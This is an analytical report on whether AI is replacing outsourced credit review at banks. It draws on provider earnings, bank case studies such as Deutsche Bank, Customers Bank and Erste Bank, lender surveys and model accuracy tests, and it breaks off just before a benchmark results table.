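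EXL's banking business shows little sign of a slowdown. EXL (2025) reported banking revenue of $121.0 million in the third quarter of 2025, up 11.7 percent from a year earlier, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was $133.9 million. Gross margin in banking, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service, fell from 37.8 to 34.8 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the whole company's margin rose slightly. Banks may have obtained lower prices because of AI, but higher wages or the cost of starting new contracts would also reduce the margin, so the fall is only weak evidence that they did.

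Capgemini's growth is weak evidence of demand for human labour, because the French company recently bought WNS, an outsourcing provider with a large staff in India. Kolena presents the $3.3 billion purchase as a plan to convert a workforce of 65,000 to AI-led delivery. Capgemini does now sell AI agents as part of its services. But it had 417,500 employees in September 2026, 62,800 more than a year earlier, and The New Indian Express attributes the increase mainly to WNS staff joining the company. The total so far shows no sign of a large reduction in the WNS workforce.

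Other providers have also added people. Cognizant had 10,100 more employees than a year earlier, though some may have come through acquisitions. Hexaware added 1,381 in one quarter, 995 of them outside IT. These increases are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of offshore work, but the companies may have hired for customer support or technology while reducing their credit teams.

### Why revenue can hide a fall in work

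A provider that charges per full-time equivalent loses income when AI speeds up its analysts, so it has a reason to charge for each completed spread or another agreed result instead.

Suppose a bank needs 10,000 spreads a year. An analyst can complete 1,000 without AI and 2,000 with it. If the provider introduces AI and agrees a price of $30 per spread, the invented figures look like this:

| | Charged per analyst, without AI | Charged per spread, with AI |
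|---|---|---|
| Spreads a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Analysts needed | 10 | 5 |
| Price | $40,000 per analyst | $30 per spread |
| Bank's annual bill | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Provider's revenue per analyst | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The bank pays a quarter less, and the number of analysts falls by half. If the provider then wins a second bank with 4,000 spreads at the same price, its revenue rises to $420,000, above the original level, but it still needs only seven analysts. A provider's revenue can therefore grow even as the number of offshore jobs per loan falls substantially. The example leaves out the cost of the software, which the provider must cover from the higher revenue per analyst.

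Genpact's pricing has moved in this direction. Its Advanced Technology Solutions business earns 70 percent of its revenue under arrangements that do not charge by full-time equivalent, and more than twice as much revenue per employee as Genpact as a whole, according to MarketBeat's *Genpact Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). If the 70 percent share also held in the third quarter, when the business brought in 29 percent of Genpact's revenue, these arrangements would account for about a fifth of the company's revenue. The figures cover all of Genpact's industries, and consulting fees could explain part of the difference in revenue per employee.

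In July 2026 Kotak Institutional Equities, an Indian brokerage, found that companies were demanding the benefits of AI upfront in long-term outsourcing contracts, before providers had fully achieved them. Financial Express' *Kotak names TCS as top large cap pick* reports that Kotak lowered its valuations of Indian IT companies' shares by up to 21 percent. It cut its revenue forecasts for the next few years by only about 0 to 1 percent, so it was predicting pressure on prices and profits rather than a collapse in sales.

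Kotak returned to the subject in November and looked at banks' use of AI agents. Indian IT companies' revenue from banking, financial services and insurance grew 6.1 percent in the year to the September 2026 quarter, according to WebIndia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026). Kotak still expected AI agents to reduce what banks pay for existing services. It saw the main pressure in software development, where some financial firms had reported productivity gains of 20 to 40 percent.

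Kotak expected banks to need fewer additional operations staff, particularly in customer service and "know your customer" work (checking who customers are and whether they pose a risk of financial crime). Its analysis supports the view that AI is holding back growth in outsourcing, but it did not mention spreading or underwriting, so any conclusion about credit review has to be inferred from other kinds of work. Earlier the same month, Kotak had also seen some hiring resume and investors worry less about whether Indian IT companies would remain relevant, according to The Tribune's *IT sector shifts focus from AI disruption to sustainable growth* (2026).

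### Banks are still sending work offshore

In the article that Acuity sponsored for Bank Director, an Acuity employee describes US regional banks using offshore teams across the life of a loan, from spreading and underwriting support to loan administration and covenant monitoring. According to the article, many such banks have offshore operations or are close to starting them, and AI is a tool that makes these teams more efficient. Acuity profits if banks believe this, and the article has no figures for credit staff, but it is at least direct testimony about lending.

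In 2026 Australia's Bendigo and Adelaide Bank signed a six-year agreement with Genpact. The Finance Sector Union expected it to affect lending assessment and fulfilment (the work of completing approved loans), according to iTnews' *Bendigo Bank rebuffs pressure to reveal staff impact of outsourcing*. The bank declined to respond to the union's claims. *Bendigo Bank IT restructure continues with Infosys, Genpact deals*, also from iTnews, quotes the bank's broader description of the agreement as providing "expertise in process optimisation and delivery" across the bank. If the union is right, the bank was outsourcing credit work at a time when AI was supposed to be ending such contracts, though Genpact may well use AI to do that work.

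A bank can also adopt AI while moving work offshore. Bank of Queensland hired Capgemini to develop AI agents, and the union later revealed that the bank would move 200 contact-centre jobs to a Capgemini centre in India. These were not lending jobs, but the case shows that an announcement about AI does not prove that software has replaced offshore workers.

Banks' own offshore offices, known as captive centres, are also growing. The six largest US banks have about 150,000 employees in captive centres in India, and UBS planned to add 2,000 people at a new one, according to The Business Times' *UBS joins foreign banks expanding India global capability hubs* (2026). US Bancorp planned to recruit around 500 people in Chennai, according to an early December article in Business Today, *US financial firms plan to hire 2,700 people in India* (2026). Across all industries, captive centres in India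 had about 2.36 million employees in the 2026 financial year. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry body, and the consultancy Zinnov project up to 2.8 million by 2030.

Many of these employees do not work on borrowers' accounts. Financial Express' *Citizens Financial Group reaches 1,000 hires at Hyderabad GCC in one year* describes a US bank's centre for cloud computing, cybersecurity, AI and software engineering ("GCC" stands for global capability centre, the industry's term for a captive centre). According to a Hindi-language report by Moneycontrol (2026), JPMorgan's plans to hire about 1,000 technology workers in India coincided with a statement that AI had reduced staffing needs by 30 to 40 percent in some parts of the bank. A captive centre's total headcount can therefore rise while it loses analysts, if it hires enough engineers.

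National Australia Bank's plans are somewhat closer to lending because they concern its business division. The Business Times' *National Australia Bank to cut 170 jobs amid offshore expansion* (2026) gives the union's figures of 447 redundancies, 277 new jobs in Australia and a separate proposal for 237 offshore jobs, mainly in India and Vietnam. A former business banking employee later shared an email from the bank that connected larger teams in India with efforts to digitise and simplify its processes, according to People Matters' *‘Until today, it's been a lovely place to work’* (2026). A recruiter in the same article attributes recent banking redundancies more to cost-cutting and reorganisation than to direct replacement by AI.

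PYMNTS's *HSBC Weighs 10% Staffing Cut as Banks Hand Off Work to AI* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that HSBC, whose captive centre in Bangalore does spreading, was considering around 20,000 job cuts, mostly in service centres. The bank had made no final decision.

### Has software replaced any lending contracts?

The best-reported case of AI displacing an outsourcing provider's staff at a bank comes from customer service. Commonwealth Bank of Australia used workers from Nutun, a Johannesburg company, for its online chat. Bloomberg reported that hundreds of those jobs disappeared as AI took on more of the conversations, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. By May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. There is good evidence that jobs were lost at Nutun, but it does not establish that the whole contract ended.

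For lending, the closest claim comes from Kolena's *AI vs. Offshore Loan Underwriting Support* (2026). Kolena writes that an unnamed private lender cut the labour needed to review UCC filings by 96 percent and the time to complete a loan file from about five days to hours. UCC filings are public notices in the United States that a creditor has a claim on a borrower's property, so reviewing them is only one part of preparing the credit file. Kolena does not say that an offshore provider did the work before, so its software may have replaced outsourced work, replaced work by the lender's own employees, or cleared a backlog.

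Some outsourcing contracts may also survive. Kolena recommends AI for urgent applications and sudden rises in volume, but accepts that offshore teams can suit steady, less urgent work. Annual reviews often fit that description, and they account for much of the repeated spreading that banks send abroad. At the prices Kolena quotes for loan processing generally, typically $400 to $600 per closed loan, a bank with few loans may also save too little to justify changing its systems.

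A bank that replaces its outsourcing provider with software still needs someone to deal with doubtful figures and sign off the loan file, so part of the work tends to return to the bank's own staff.

### Has the work returned to banks?

The strongest evidence that outsourced work has returned in-house comes from Challapally and colleagues, who describe companies replacing outsourcing contracts and consultants with internal AI capabilities. They do not identify a lender that did this with credit review. First Internet Bank of Indiana has used AI agents to cut compliance review for government-backed small-business loans from 8–10 hours to under one hour, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). This makes in-house review look practical, but PYMNTS does not report that the bank had previously outsourced the work.

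The economic argument for bringing work back in-house is plausible. In *When AI breaks the BPO model*, Wilson and Cameron expect financial companies to automate simple, high-volume processes themselves, because low wages were the main reason to outsource them. They expect complex, regulated work with many exceptions to stay with providers that can run AI under strict controls. They cite no cases, and they write for Efficio, a procurement consultancy that can earn fees by helping companies renegotiate outsourcing contracts.

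Spreading involves both simple, repetitive work and judgement. An analyst may copy an operating profit of $900,000 into a template, but must also recognise that $100,000 of it is an insurance gain. A bank might automate the copying and leave the adjustments to an experienced analyst at headquarters, in a captive centre or at an outside provider. Where that analyst works would depend as much on wages, skills and contracts as on what AI can do.

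Many organisations have also found savings harder to achieve than they expected. In a Deloitte survey of shared-service operations, which handle functions such as finance for the rest of a company, fewer than 10 percent had gained meaningful financial benefits from generative AI. Deloitte's *Reshaping finance operations* reports that many organisations expected efficiency gains of 20 to 60 percent, but a meaningful share achieved less than 10 percent. Poor data was among the most common obstacles. A bank that cancelled its offshore contract would face the same obstacle if its templates were inconsistent or its accounts were scattered across several systems, and it would no longer have the provider's experienced staff to work around the problem.

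### Providers that keep the contract and use AI

The most specific lending case comes from Evalueserve, which already helped banks write credit memos. *Global Bank Uses AI Agents to Automate Credit Memo Creation* (2025) describes a system the company built for an unnamed global bank whose memos ran to 50–60 pages. The agents first learn the memos' structure and sources from the bank's previous ones. They then take adjusted figures from Evalueserve's spreading software, add material from filings and presentations, and write and check the text. The bank's relationship managers and Evalueserve's credit analysts review the result and can trace statements to the source documents.

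Evalueserve reports a 30 to 40 percent reduction in the manual effort needed for a first draft, so a draft that took an analyst ten hours would now take six or seven. The figure comes from the seller and leaves out any extra time spent on the final review. A system that had taken over the task would probably have reduced the effort much more, even with the weaker models available in 2025. Evalueserve kept its analysts in the process, which is evidence that a provider has retained lending work and that its staff now check AI output.

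Acuity, which has more than 7,800 analysts and technologists, has taken a similar approach on a larger scale. TechIntelPro's *acuity analytics launches agentic ai platform for finance* reports that the company tested its AI agents with 30 clients over a year before offering them to more than 600 financial institutions. The agents cover credit among other areas, and analysts still validate and review the output, according to TechFinitive's *Acuity Analytics’ agentic AI platform aims to bring discipline to financial services*.

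Acuity claims a 20 to 40 percent improvement in accuracy and operational efficiency, but combines the two measures in one figure. If a team already gets 95 percent of fields right, its accuracy cannot rise by 20 percent, so Acuity may mean that errors fell by that amount, or that most of the gain was in speed. Without a definition, a bank cannot use the figure to work out how many analysts it still needs.

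Genpact summarises the new arrangement as "machine-processed, human-validated". Its AI agents do the bulk of the processing, and its employees provide judgement and take responsibility. One of its new contracts is with Volkswagen Financial Services Portugal, a car-finance company, though that contract may not cover credit review. Elsewhere Genpact says its experts validate exceptions and train the models, which is a narrower job than checking every file. An analyst who sees only exceptions may never look at a clearly printed operating profit that includes a one-off insurance payment.

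Customers have reasons to accept this arrangement. Challapally and colleagues quote a head of procurement at a global consumer goods company who would rather wait for an existing outsourcing partner's AI than switch to an unknown supplier, because the partner already understands the company's policies and processes. The same reason applies at least as strongly to a bank that has spent years teaching a provider its template, its definition of cash flow and its rules for adjusting accounts.

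### What happens to the offshore analysts

The effect on jobs depends on how much of the analysts' time AI saves and how much new work arrives. If AI cuts the time spent on first drafts by 35 percent, the middle of Evalueserve's range, 65 analysts could produce the drafts that once took 100. The number of memos would have to grow by about 54 percent to keep all 100 fully occupied. If first drafts take up only half of the analysts' time and the rest of their work is unchanged, the overall saving is 17.5 percent, and the number of memos would have to grow by only about 21 percent.

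Some new review work is likely. Regional US banks hold about $1.5 trillion of commercial real estate debt, according to the Acuity employee, and refinancing and monitoring that debt creates more reviews. Cheaper reviews might also lead banks to check borrowers every quarter instead of every year. But an AI system can do much of the added work, so more reviews won't necessarily create more jobs.

Providers can shrink teams without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. Kolena puts annual staff turnover in offshore underwriting support at 15 to 30 percent. At 20 percent, a team of 100 would shrink to 80 within a year without replacements. A growing provider might also move some of the remaining staff to other clients. This matches Kotak's expectation that banks will need fewer people to support growth and replace staff who leave.

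New graduates would probably feel such a change first, because copying figures and writing first drafts are typical junior tasks. Hiring plans at Indian captive centres do not yet show a general move away from junior staff. Prokerala's *52 pc of India's GCCs eye workforce expansion in FY27* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 52 percent of centres planned to increase their workforce and 26 percent expected reductions. New graduates and people with up to five years' experience made up 46 percent of expected hiring. But the survey covered all industries, and nearly half of the centres wanted AI-related skills for more than a quarter of their vacancies. The hiring figures do not separate graduates hired to build or supervise AI systems from those hired to spread accounts.

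## What have banks and lenders put into use?

Several banks now use AI in business lending. Most of the banks that explain how they use it say it helps prepare the credit file, and they report that it saves a lot of time gathering documents and drafting text. Fewer banks report that AI has shortened the credit decision, and those that do give less detail about how. Nearly all the figures come from the lenders or from companies that sell them software, so the figures probably describe the projects that went well.

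### Decisions in minutes at Deutsche Bank

Deutsche Bank, Germany's largest lender, uses AI in lending to companies. Its technology chief, Marie-Jeanne Deverdun, told Reuters in October 2026 that the project had gone live in the summer. She said some decisions on smaller companies now took minutes instead of weeks, and some on multinational corporations took weeks instead of months.

The German version of the interview is more cautious. In *Deutsche Bank macht sich fit für die "KI-Ökonomie"*, Sims and Ersen (2026) present the shorter times for multinationals as one of Deverdun's goals and write that the project has started. For smaller companies, they quote him as "talking about" minutes instead of weeks, which could be a result or a target. In one version of the interview, AI speeds up product development at Citigroup by up to 40 percent, while in the other it speeds up "certain decisions"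 by that amount, so at least one version is loosely worded.

Neither version explains what the AI does, who did the work before or who signs off. Deverdun's figures are consistent with AI making the credit decision at Deutsche Bank by approving simple loans within set limits, as software does for many credit cards. They are also consistent with AI only preparing the file, which an officer then reads and approves within a few minutes. Deverdun also described ADA, the platform on which the bank builds, monitors and controls its AI agents, but did not say whether the lending project runs on it.

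### Seven-day closings at Customers Bank

Customers Bank, a Pennsylvania lender whose parent company has about $27 billion in assets, announced in April 2026 that AI would collect documents, prepare credit memos and legal documents, and monitor loans and collateral after closing. Its bankers would concentrate on structuring deals and looking after clients. OpenAI's engineers work alongside the bank's staff on the system. The parent, Customers Bancorp (2026), reported in July that a pilot had closed selected commercial loans in seven days, compared with 30 to 60 days typically.

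In Customers Bancorp's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Sam Sidhu said the pilot covered both ordinary business loans and commercial real estate loans, and cut closing time by 85 percent. That implies a starting point of about 47 days. In April, according to Banking Dive, Sidhu had put the bank's usual time at 30 to 45 days, and on the July call he gave 30 to 60 days as the industry norm. Measured from 30 days, the reduction is 77 percent. That would still be a large improvement, but the bank selected the loans for the pilot. If it picked simple ones from borrowers with complete paperwork, they would have closed sooner than average even without AI.

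The seven days also cover much more than the credit decision. Closing includes underwriting, collecting documents and negotiating the legal terms, and Sidhu gave no separate time for approval. Much of the time saved could come from faster legal drafting, so the bank could close a loan five weeks earlier without its credit committee working any faster.

In July, Customers Bank still listed broad deployment among its aims for 2026. By late October, it was extending the process beyond the pilot, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026).

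### Drafting memos and spreading accounts

Relationship managers at Taishin Bank in Taiwan used to spend up to 20 hours on one credit report, collecting accounts, tax records and news from more than a dozen platforms. With a memo-writing tool from Moody's they need four, according to Moody's *How Taishin Bank used AI to amplify human expertise in credit analysis*, which retells an interview that the bank gave to a Taiwanese magazine. The bank now produces over 4,300 reports a year, so the tool would save about 69,000 hours a year, or the work of around 35 people, if every report had previously taken 20 hours. The actual saving is smaller because 20 hours was the maximum. Taishin's technology chief said the aim was to leave the tedious tasks to AI and the judgement to people, so the remaining four hours presumably contain most of the analysis.

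A large European bank bought the same kind of tool because it wanted to replace the outside provider that wrote many of its credit memos and bring the work in-house. Moody's *Case study* reports that the software produced first drafts in under 15 minutes, compared with the usual two weeks. This comparison overstates the labour saved, because the two weeks include days when nobody was working on the memo, and an analyst still has to check and complete the software's draft. The hours saved at Taishin are a better guide to how much work AI has removed.

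In the European bank's trial, the tool's templates were too rigid for the bank's varied borrowers, so the first live version uses a template made for one part of the portfolio, with others to follow. Moody's does not name the bank or say that the outsourcing contract has ended. The outsourcing provider may well still be writing the memos for the other borrowers in the meantime.

There are fewer measurements for financial spreading. In *AI with humans in the loop*, Arderne describes an unnamed lender to small businesses where spreading fell from 35 hours per analyst a month to two. Arderne co-founded Sea.dev, which sells the software. The AI drafts the spread, an analyst reviews and corrects every field, and the system uses the corrections to improve its instructions. Arderne recommends putting such a system into use when it is 80 percent right and letting analysts fix the rest. It is unclear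 how closely analysts can review the drafts in two hours a month. An analyst who handles 20 sets of accounts a month would have six minutes for each, including corrections.

Larger lenders have bought spreading software too, mostly for loans that the US Small Business Administration (SBA) partly guarantees. Casca (2026) announced that Celtic Bank in Salt Lake City had chosen its platform. Casca says the platform turns hours of spreading and analysis into minutes, but this describes the product in general, not a result at Celtic, which had only just signed up. Casca's customers also include Live Oak Bank, which leads the SBA's main loan programme by value, and Huntington National Bank, which leads it by number of loans. Around the time of the Celtic deal, Live Oak's president still described the rollout as unfinished, according to Casca's *How AI is quickly overhauling one segment of SBA lending*.

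Reports from other large institutions are more modest. EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a global bank that used AI to make its review of commercial loan documents faster, more accurate and more consistent. EY sells advice on such projects, and better document review does not show that the bank's credit decisions changed. US Bank, the farm lender CoBank and the mortgage company Rocket presented their uses of generative AI at an event run by Amazon's cloud business in May 2026. Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, judged the examples more practical than transformational and found that all three had trouble with data.

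### Compliance checks at First Internet Bank

First Internet Bank of Indiana is often cited as a case of AI in loan review. Its best-known result is a cut in fraud and sanctions checks on SBA loan applicants from 8–10 hours to under one, according to Bretton AI, which supplied the agents. The agents look for signs of fraud, search sanctions lists and verify the business before an analyst opens the file. The analyst then concentrates on the high-risk points and makes the decision. A lender needs these checks before it can lend, but they don't involve spreading the accounts or calculating the DSCR. For the manufacturer with the insurance gain, they would confirm that the company exists and that its owner is not under sanctions, but would not examine the $100,000.

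First Internet Bank uses a different system, made by Parlay Finance, for more of the financial work. The bank announced it in October 2025 as a way to remove manual tasks and give its SBA lending staff more insight for their decisions. The system draws on financial statements, tax records and credit bureaus. The companies expected efficiency to rise by as much as 50 percent, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Integrates Parlay Finance's AI-Native Loan Intelligence System*. The bank's evidence is therefore weaker for the part of its lending that most resembles outsourced financial review, because the 50 percent figure is a forecast, while the reduction to under an hour is a reported result.

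### Checking loans already made

Banks also use AI to re-examine existing loans. The loan review team at Old National Bank, a US bank with $73 billion in assets, was under pressure from a growing commercial portfolio and more complex borrowers. Abrigo's case study *How Old National Bank increased loan review efficiency and capacity* reports that the company's own AI assistant made reviewers 31 percent more efficient on average. If that means 31 percent more reviews in the same number of hours, each review takes about 24 percent less time. The reviewers remain accountable for the results. In a longer version of the case study, the bank's head of innovation for credit review says the tool has also made reviews more consistent.

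b1Bank, in Louisiana, has used software from the London company Covecta to expand its loan reviews. In November 2026, nine months after the partnership began, chief executive Jude Melville estimated that the technology cost about a tenth as much as hiring more employees for the same work, as Lowe (2026), in *How b1Bank is using its AI partnership with Covecta*, reports. Melville was comparing the software with people the bank would otherwise have had to hire, so the estimate is not evidence that anyone lost a job.

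### Lenders in India

State Bank of India, India's largest lender, reports by far the largest volume. In the financial year to March 2026, it used AI and digital data to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of loans to small and medium-sized businesses, according to Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026). No loan was larger than ₹50 million, so there were at least close to 20,000 loans. The bank combines sales-tax filings, account data and credit bureau scores in a "business rule engine", software that applies the bank's rules to each applicant. Relationship managers used to gather this information and do the preliminary analysis.

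Much of this differs from having a language model read a company's accounts, because tax filings and bank transactions already arrive as structured data that rule-based software can process without interpreting footnotes. The bank's corporate banking agent does resemble outsourced review, since it reads financial documents, fills in the loan system and analyses risk, but the bank is still piloting it. Mint does not report whether a person approves each of the smaller loans, so the rule engine may recommend decisions or make them.

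Managing director Rama Mohan Rao Amara also said that fewer of these borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, but Mint does not report the delinquency rates. Businesses with a full digital record may be safer borrowers anyway, and those that borrowed within the past year have had little time to fall behind.

The large figures announced by India's non-bank lenders mostly concern sales. Outlook Business' *From Call Centres to Credit Underwriting* reports that AI at Bajaj Finance processed 20 million calls, which led to 100,000 new loan offers. AI-powered call centres accounted for about ₹16 billion of loans in one quarter, roughly 10 percent of the company's lending. These figures don't show that AI reviewed anyone's finances, because a call centre can find borrowers without assessing them. Bajaj also extracts data from 43 kinds of document with 95 to 96 percent accuracy. That is closer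 to preparing a credit file, although the documents may be identity papers rather than financial accounts.

Two other companies in the article do mention underwriting. Tata Capital calls itself an early investor in underwriting driven by generative AI, and Poonawalla Fincorp describes an "AI-first" approach, but the article has no results for either. An executive at CredAble, a digital banking platform, says in the article that a 14-day manual process "can become" a 14-minute one with human oversight, but he was describing what is possible and did not attribute the result to a lender.

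### Who did the work before

The table below compares the cases that a lender or its supplier has described in some detail. "Not stated" means the descriptions of the project do not make this clear.

| Lender | Work that AI does | Stage | Who did it before | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | Part of corporate lending decisions | Live since summer 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
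| Customers Bank | Documents, credit memos, legal drafts | Pilot complete, now expanding | Apparently its own bankers | Structure the deal; approver not stated |
| Taishin Bank | Credit reports | Live | Relationship managers | Judge the risk and decide |
| Large European bank | First drafts of credit memos | Live for one part of the portfolio | Outside provider, for many memos | Complete the analysis; approver not stated |
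| First Internet Bank | Fraud, sanctions and business checks | Live | Its own analysts | Examine high-risk points and decide |
| Old National Bank | Parts of the review of existing loans | Live | Its own reviewers | Remain accountable for the review |
| State Bank of India | Data gathering and assessment for small-business loans | Live | Relationship managers | Not stated |

Only the European bank is known to have outsourced the work before using AI. In most of the other cases, AI took over tasks from the bank's own employees, often relationship managers who did clerical work between client meetings. First Internet Bank runs its whole business from one office in Indiana. These deployments are weak evidence that AI has taken over *outsourced* financial review, though they show that it can do similar work.

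The cases may understate how often AI replaces a provider. A bank gains little from announcing that it has dropped a provider, and may still depend on that provider for other work. It is much easier to say that relationship managers now have more time for customers. Banks may also count staff in their captive centres as their "own analysts" in such announcements.

### What lenders say about staff

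First Internet Bank says it intends to make more loans with the same staff. After compliance reviews became faster, the manager of its SBA lending asked whether to reduce staff, and chief executive David Becker replied, "No, I want you to do twice as much business." The bank estimates that the agents free 24,300 hours a year across four kinds of compliance work, as PYMNTS reports, or about the working time of 13 employees. Becker's plan relies on faster compliance checks on loan applications, not faster review of the borrower's finances. Bretton AI gives no loan figures to show whether business has doubled.

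Customers Bancorp similarly says its AI tools let it handle more transactions without adding staff, according to finanzen.at's *Customers Bancorp* (2026), a summary of the company's October earnings call. In July, the company put the time saved across the bank at 46,000 hours or more, equivalent to 24 full-time employees. That is about 3 percent of its workforce and fewer than the 40 people then working on its AI projects. The figure covers every department, so the share for credit work must be smaller. Salary costs rose in the second quarter partly because the company had more employees, as it was also recruiting teams of bankers from elsewhere. It paid $1 million in severance that quarter but did not connect this with AI.

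In October 2026 the British bank Barclays said it was cutting around 5,000 jobs that year, about 5 percent of its staff, as it uses AI. Reuters does not connect these cuts with credit review, and they could fall mainly on customer service, technology or administration. The cuts are evidence that the bank expects to need fewer people overall, but not that it expects to need fewer credit analysts.

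A lender can also keep its promise not to dismiss anyone and still employ fewer people than it otherwise would. If First Internet Bank doubles its SBA lending with the same team, it avoids hiring a second team. b1Bank's estimate also compares software with new hires. Announcements of job cuts would not show this effect. A growing bank can achieve it more easily than one with flat loan volumes.

### How many lenders use AI in credit work

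No recent survey measures precisely how many lenders use generative AI or AI agents to review borrowers' finances. In a 2026 study of lending in Germany by the consultancy Cofinpro, almost nine in ten respondents said they use AI tools in the credit process ("KI-Tools im Kreditprozess"). A year earlier, according to the study, use in live operations was still the exception. The phrase "AI tools" could cover anything from a chatbot that summarises industry news to an agent that prepares a whole credit file. Cofinpro advises financial companies on such projects, so it benefits from the impression that they are spreading quickly.

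The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, surveyed 196 firms across the industry. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86 percent use AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, and that 80 percent use AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. This survey is better for judging how common agents are, because regulators ran it and the sample is large. But it includes firms that do not lend, and a bank that uses agents only to write software counts as a user. About 31 percent of the reported AI systems were in operations and IT.

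The research firm Celent surveyed 106 consumer lenders in the United States and found that two-thirds either had generative AI in production or were still developing it. One question asked where they used AI for "Document imaging/data extraction (OCR, RPA, or ACR)" in consumer lending. Those abbreviations include optical character recognition and robotic process automation, so some positive answers may not involve language models. A company that sells AI lending software hosts the survey on its website.

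Moody's found that 18 percent of respondents to its Asia-Pacific lending survey were using generative AI in production. Cofinpro's figure was nearly 90 percent, but the difference is probably due more to the questions than to the regions, since "AI tools" covers far more than live generative AI.

Surveys agree more on which tasks lenders give to AI first. American Bankers Association members favour document review, research and policy analysis over autonomous decisions, and keep generative AI under tight control, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA survey* (2026). The credit firms surveyed in TechInformed's *Credit firms with more AI governance report higher impact* had also adopted AI more for drafting, analysis and research, which are easier to check, than for decisions. Forrester's *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending* places the early uses of agents mainly in the middle and back office,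 where staff prepare and process loans. In Germany, only 30 percent of Cofinpro's respondents considered the credit vote a suitable use of AI, the lowest share for any task.

Results have improved since McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business* found mixed progress among 44 institutions in late 2024. Cofinpro found that about half of the German lenders already using AI had sped up their processes by 11 to 25 percent, and another quarter by more than 25 percent. These gains are far smaller than the 80 to 90 percent in the suppliers' case studies, but both can be accurate because suppliers usually report the time for one task at a satisfied customer, while a lender's whole process also includes waiting for the borrower's documents, valuing the collateral and getting approval. If drafting the memo takes a quarter of the total time and AI cuts that time by 80 percent, the whole process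 becomes only 20 percent shorter.

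## How accurate is AI at this work?

Recent language models get most of the work right in tests, but accuracy varies widely between tasks, and many of the tests use invented or simplified files. However, a test at Erste Bank in Austria used real corporate loan applications. Florentina Voboril describes it in an October 2026 report on a policy checker she built there during an internship.

### Policy checks at Erste Bank

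An account manager preparing a loan application at Erste Bank must know which of the bank's rules apply to it. The main policy document has 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs, and an annex lists 16 kinds of policy exception that staff must flag. Voboril divided the checking into two steps and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for both.

In the first step, the model reads each of the 90 paragraphs and decides whether it sets a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application. Many only define terms or state who may approve what. If a paragraph does set a requirement, the model checks sample applications to confirm that the relevant information would be there, then writes the rule in a fixed format with its conditions and exceptions. Voboril ran this step five times. Each run produced 34 to 36 rules, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five, including all 16 that an expert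 considered critical. This is good evidence that the step is consistent but weaker evidence that the list is complete, since the model could overlook the same paragraph every time. Staff can correct the list before anyone uses it, which is one reason to keep the two steps separate.

In the second step, the model checks an application against one rule at a time. Voboril kept the 36 rules that appeared in at least three runs and applied them to 11 applications, for a total of 396 checks.

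| Verdict | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | 73.2% |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10.4% |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 9.6% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6.3% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 0.5% |

The checker correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew of in these applications. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but returned "compliant" because the application disclosed it. That miss would do little harm, since the approver could read about it there.

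The other miss is more serious. The new loan had no covenants, but the application ended with a list of covenants from an earlier loan. The model couldn't determine which loan they belonged to, so it didn't flag that the new loan had none. A hurried person could make the same mistake, but the checker should have returned "manual review required", its verdict for doubtful cases.

The checker also found problems that staff had missed, including an exception for missing collateral and an environmental risk section that nobody had filled in. It reported that one application had no industry risk analysis, but only because Voboril had not given it all the documents.

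These results are promising, but the sample is very small. Eleven out of 13 is 85 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent. The checker returned something other than "compliant" 106 times, almost ten times per application. Some of these warnings were correct, some repeated one another because related rules cover the same topic, and some were wrong. An expert reviewed only selected findings, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, though Voboril found that the checker tends to flag too much rather than too little. Every application in the test contained a known exception, so the results don't show how many warnings a clean application would produce.

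The checker also relies on the figures in the application, so it would probably pass the manufacturer with the insurance gain.

### Loan decisions and the reasons for them

Erste Bank's checker helps prepare the credit file. Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, tested models on the credit decision itself by having them recommend whether to fund or reject a small-business loan. They had 8,400 financial reports averaging 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. They trained five models on 4,800 reports and used the rest, in three sets of 1,200, for successive rounds of testing and improvement. Over the three rounds, three experts judged the models' decisions and explanations on 70 samples.

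The best model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.816 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and wrong answers. BERT, the oldest type of model, scored 0.164.

All five models are small enough to run on a laptop and far behind current ones, so their scores are weak evidence of what a bank could achieve today. The reports were also much shorter than a real set of accounts with notes. Sachan and colleagues don't say whether the "correct" answer was a lender's past decision or the borrower's later repayment. If it was the lender's decision, a model would score well by repeating the lender's mistakes.

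A lender also needs the right reasons for a decision, especially when it refuses someone. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, trained two credit scoring models on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub and calculated which facts about each borrower had influenced the score most. Three language models nearly always repeated the top factors correctly when given this ranking, but when they had to work it out themselves, their answers generally matched it poorly. Worked examples helped with the simpler scoring model but not consistently with the more complex one. These language models are no longer the newest, but the result supports calculating the reasons from the scoring model and using a language model only to put them into words.

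### Questions about mortgage files

More recent scores come from *MortarBench*, a set of 188 test cases made from 47 questions like those loan officers ask a chatbot, such as which deposits count as large or whether the payroll deposits match the applicant's stated employer. Its developers could not publish real bank statements, so they generated artificial ones from the statistics of 300 real statements. They then edited each case to produce a known answer.

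The table shows the share of cases that some of the models answered exactly right, then F1 scores (out of 100) for three types of question.

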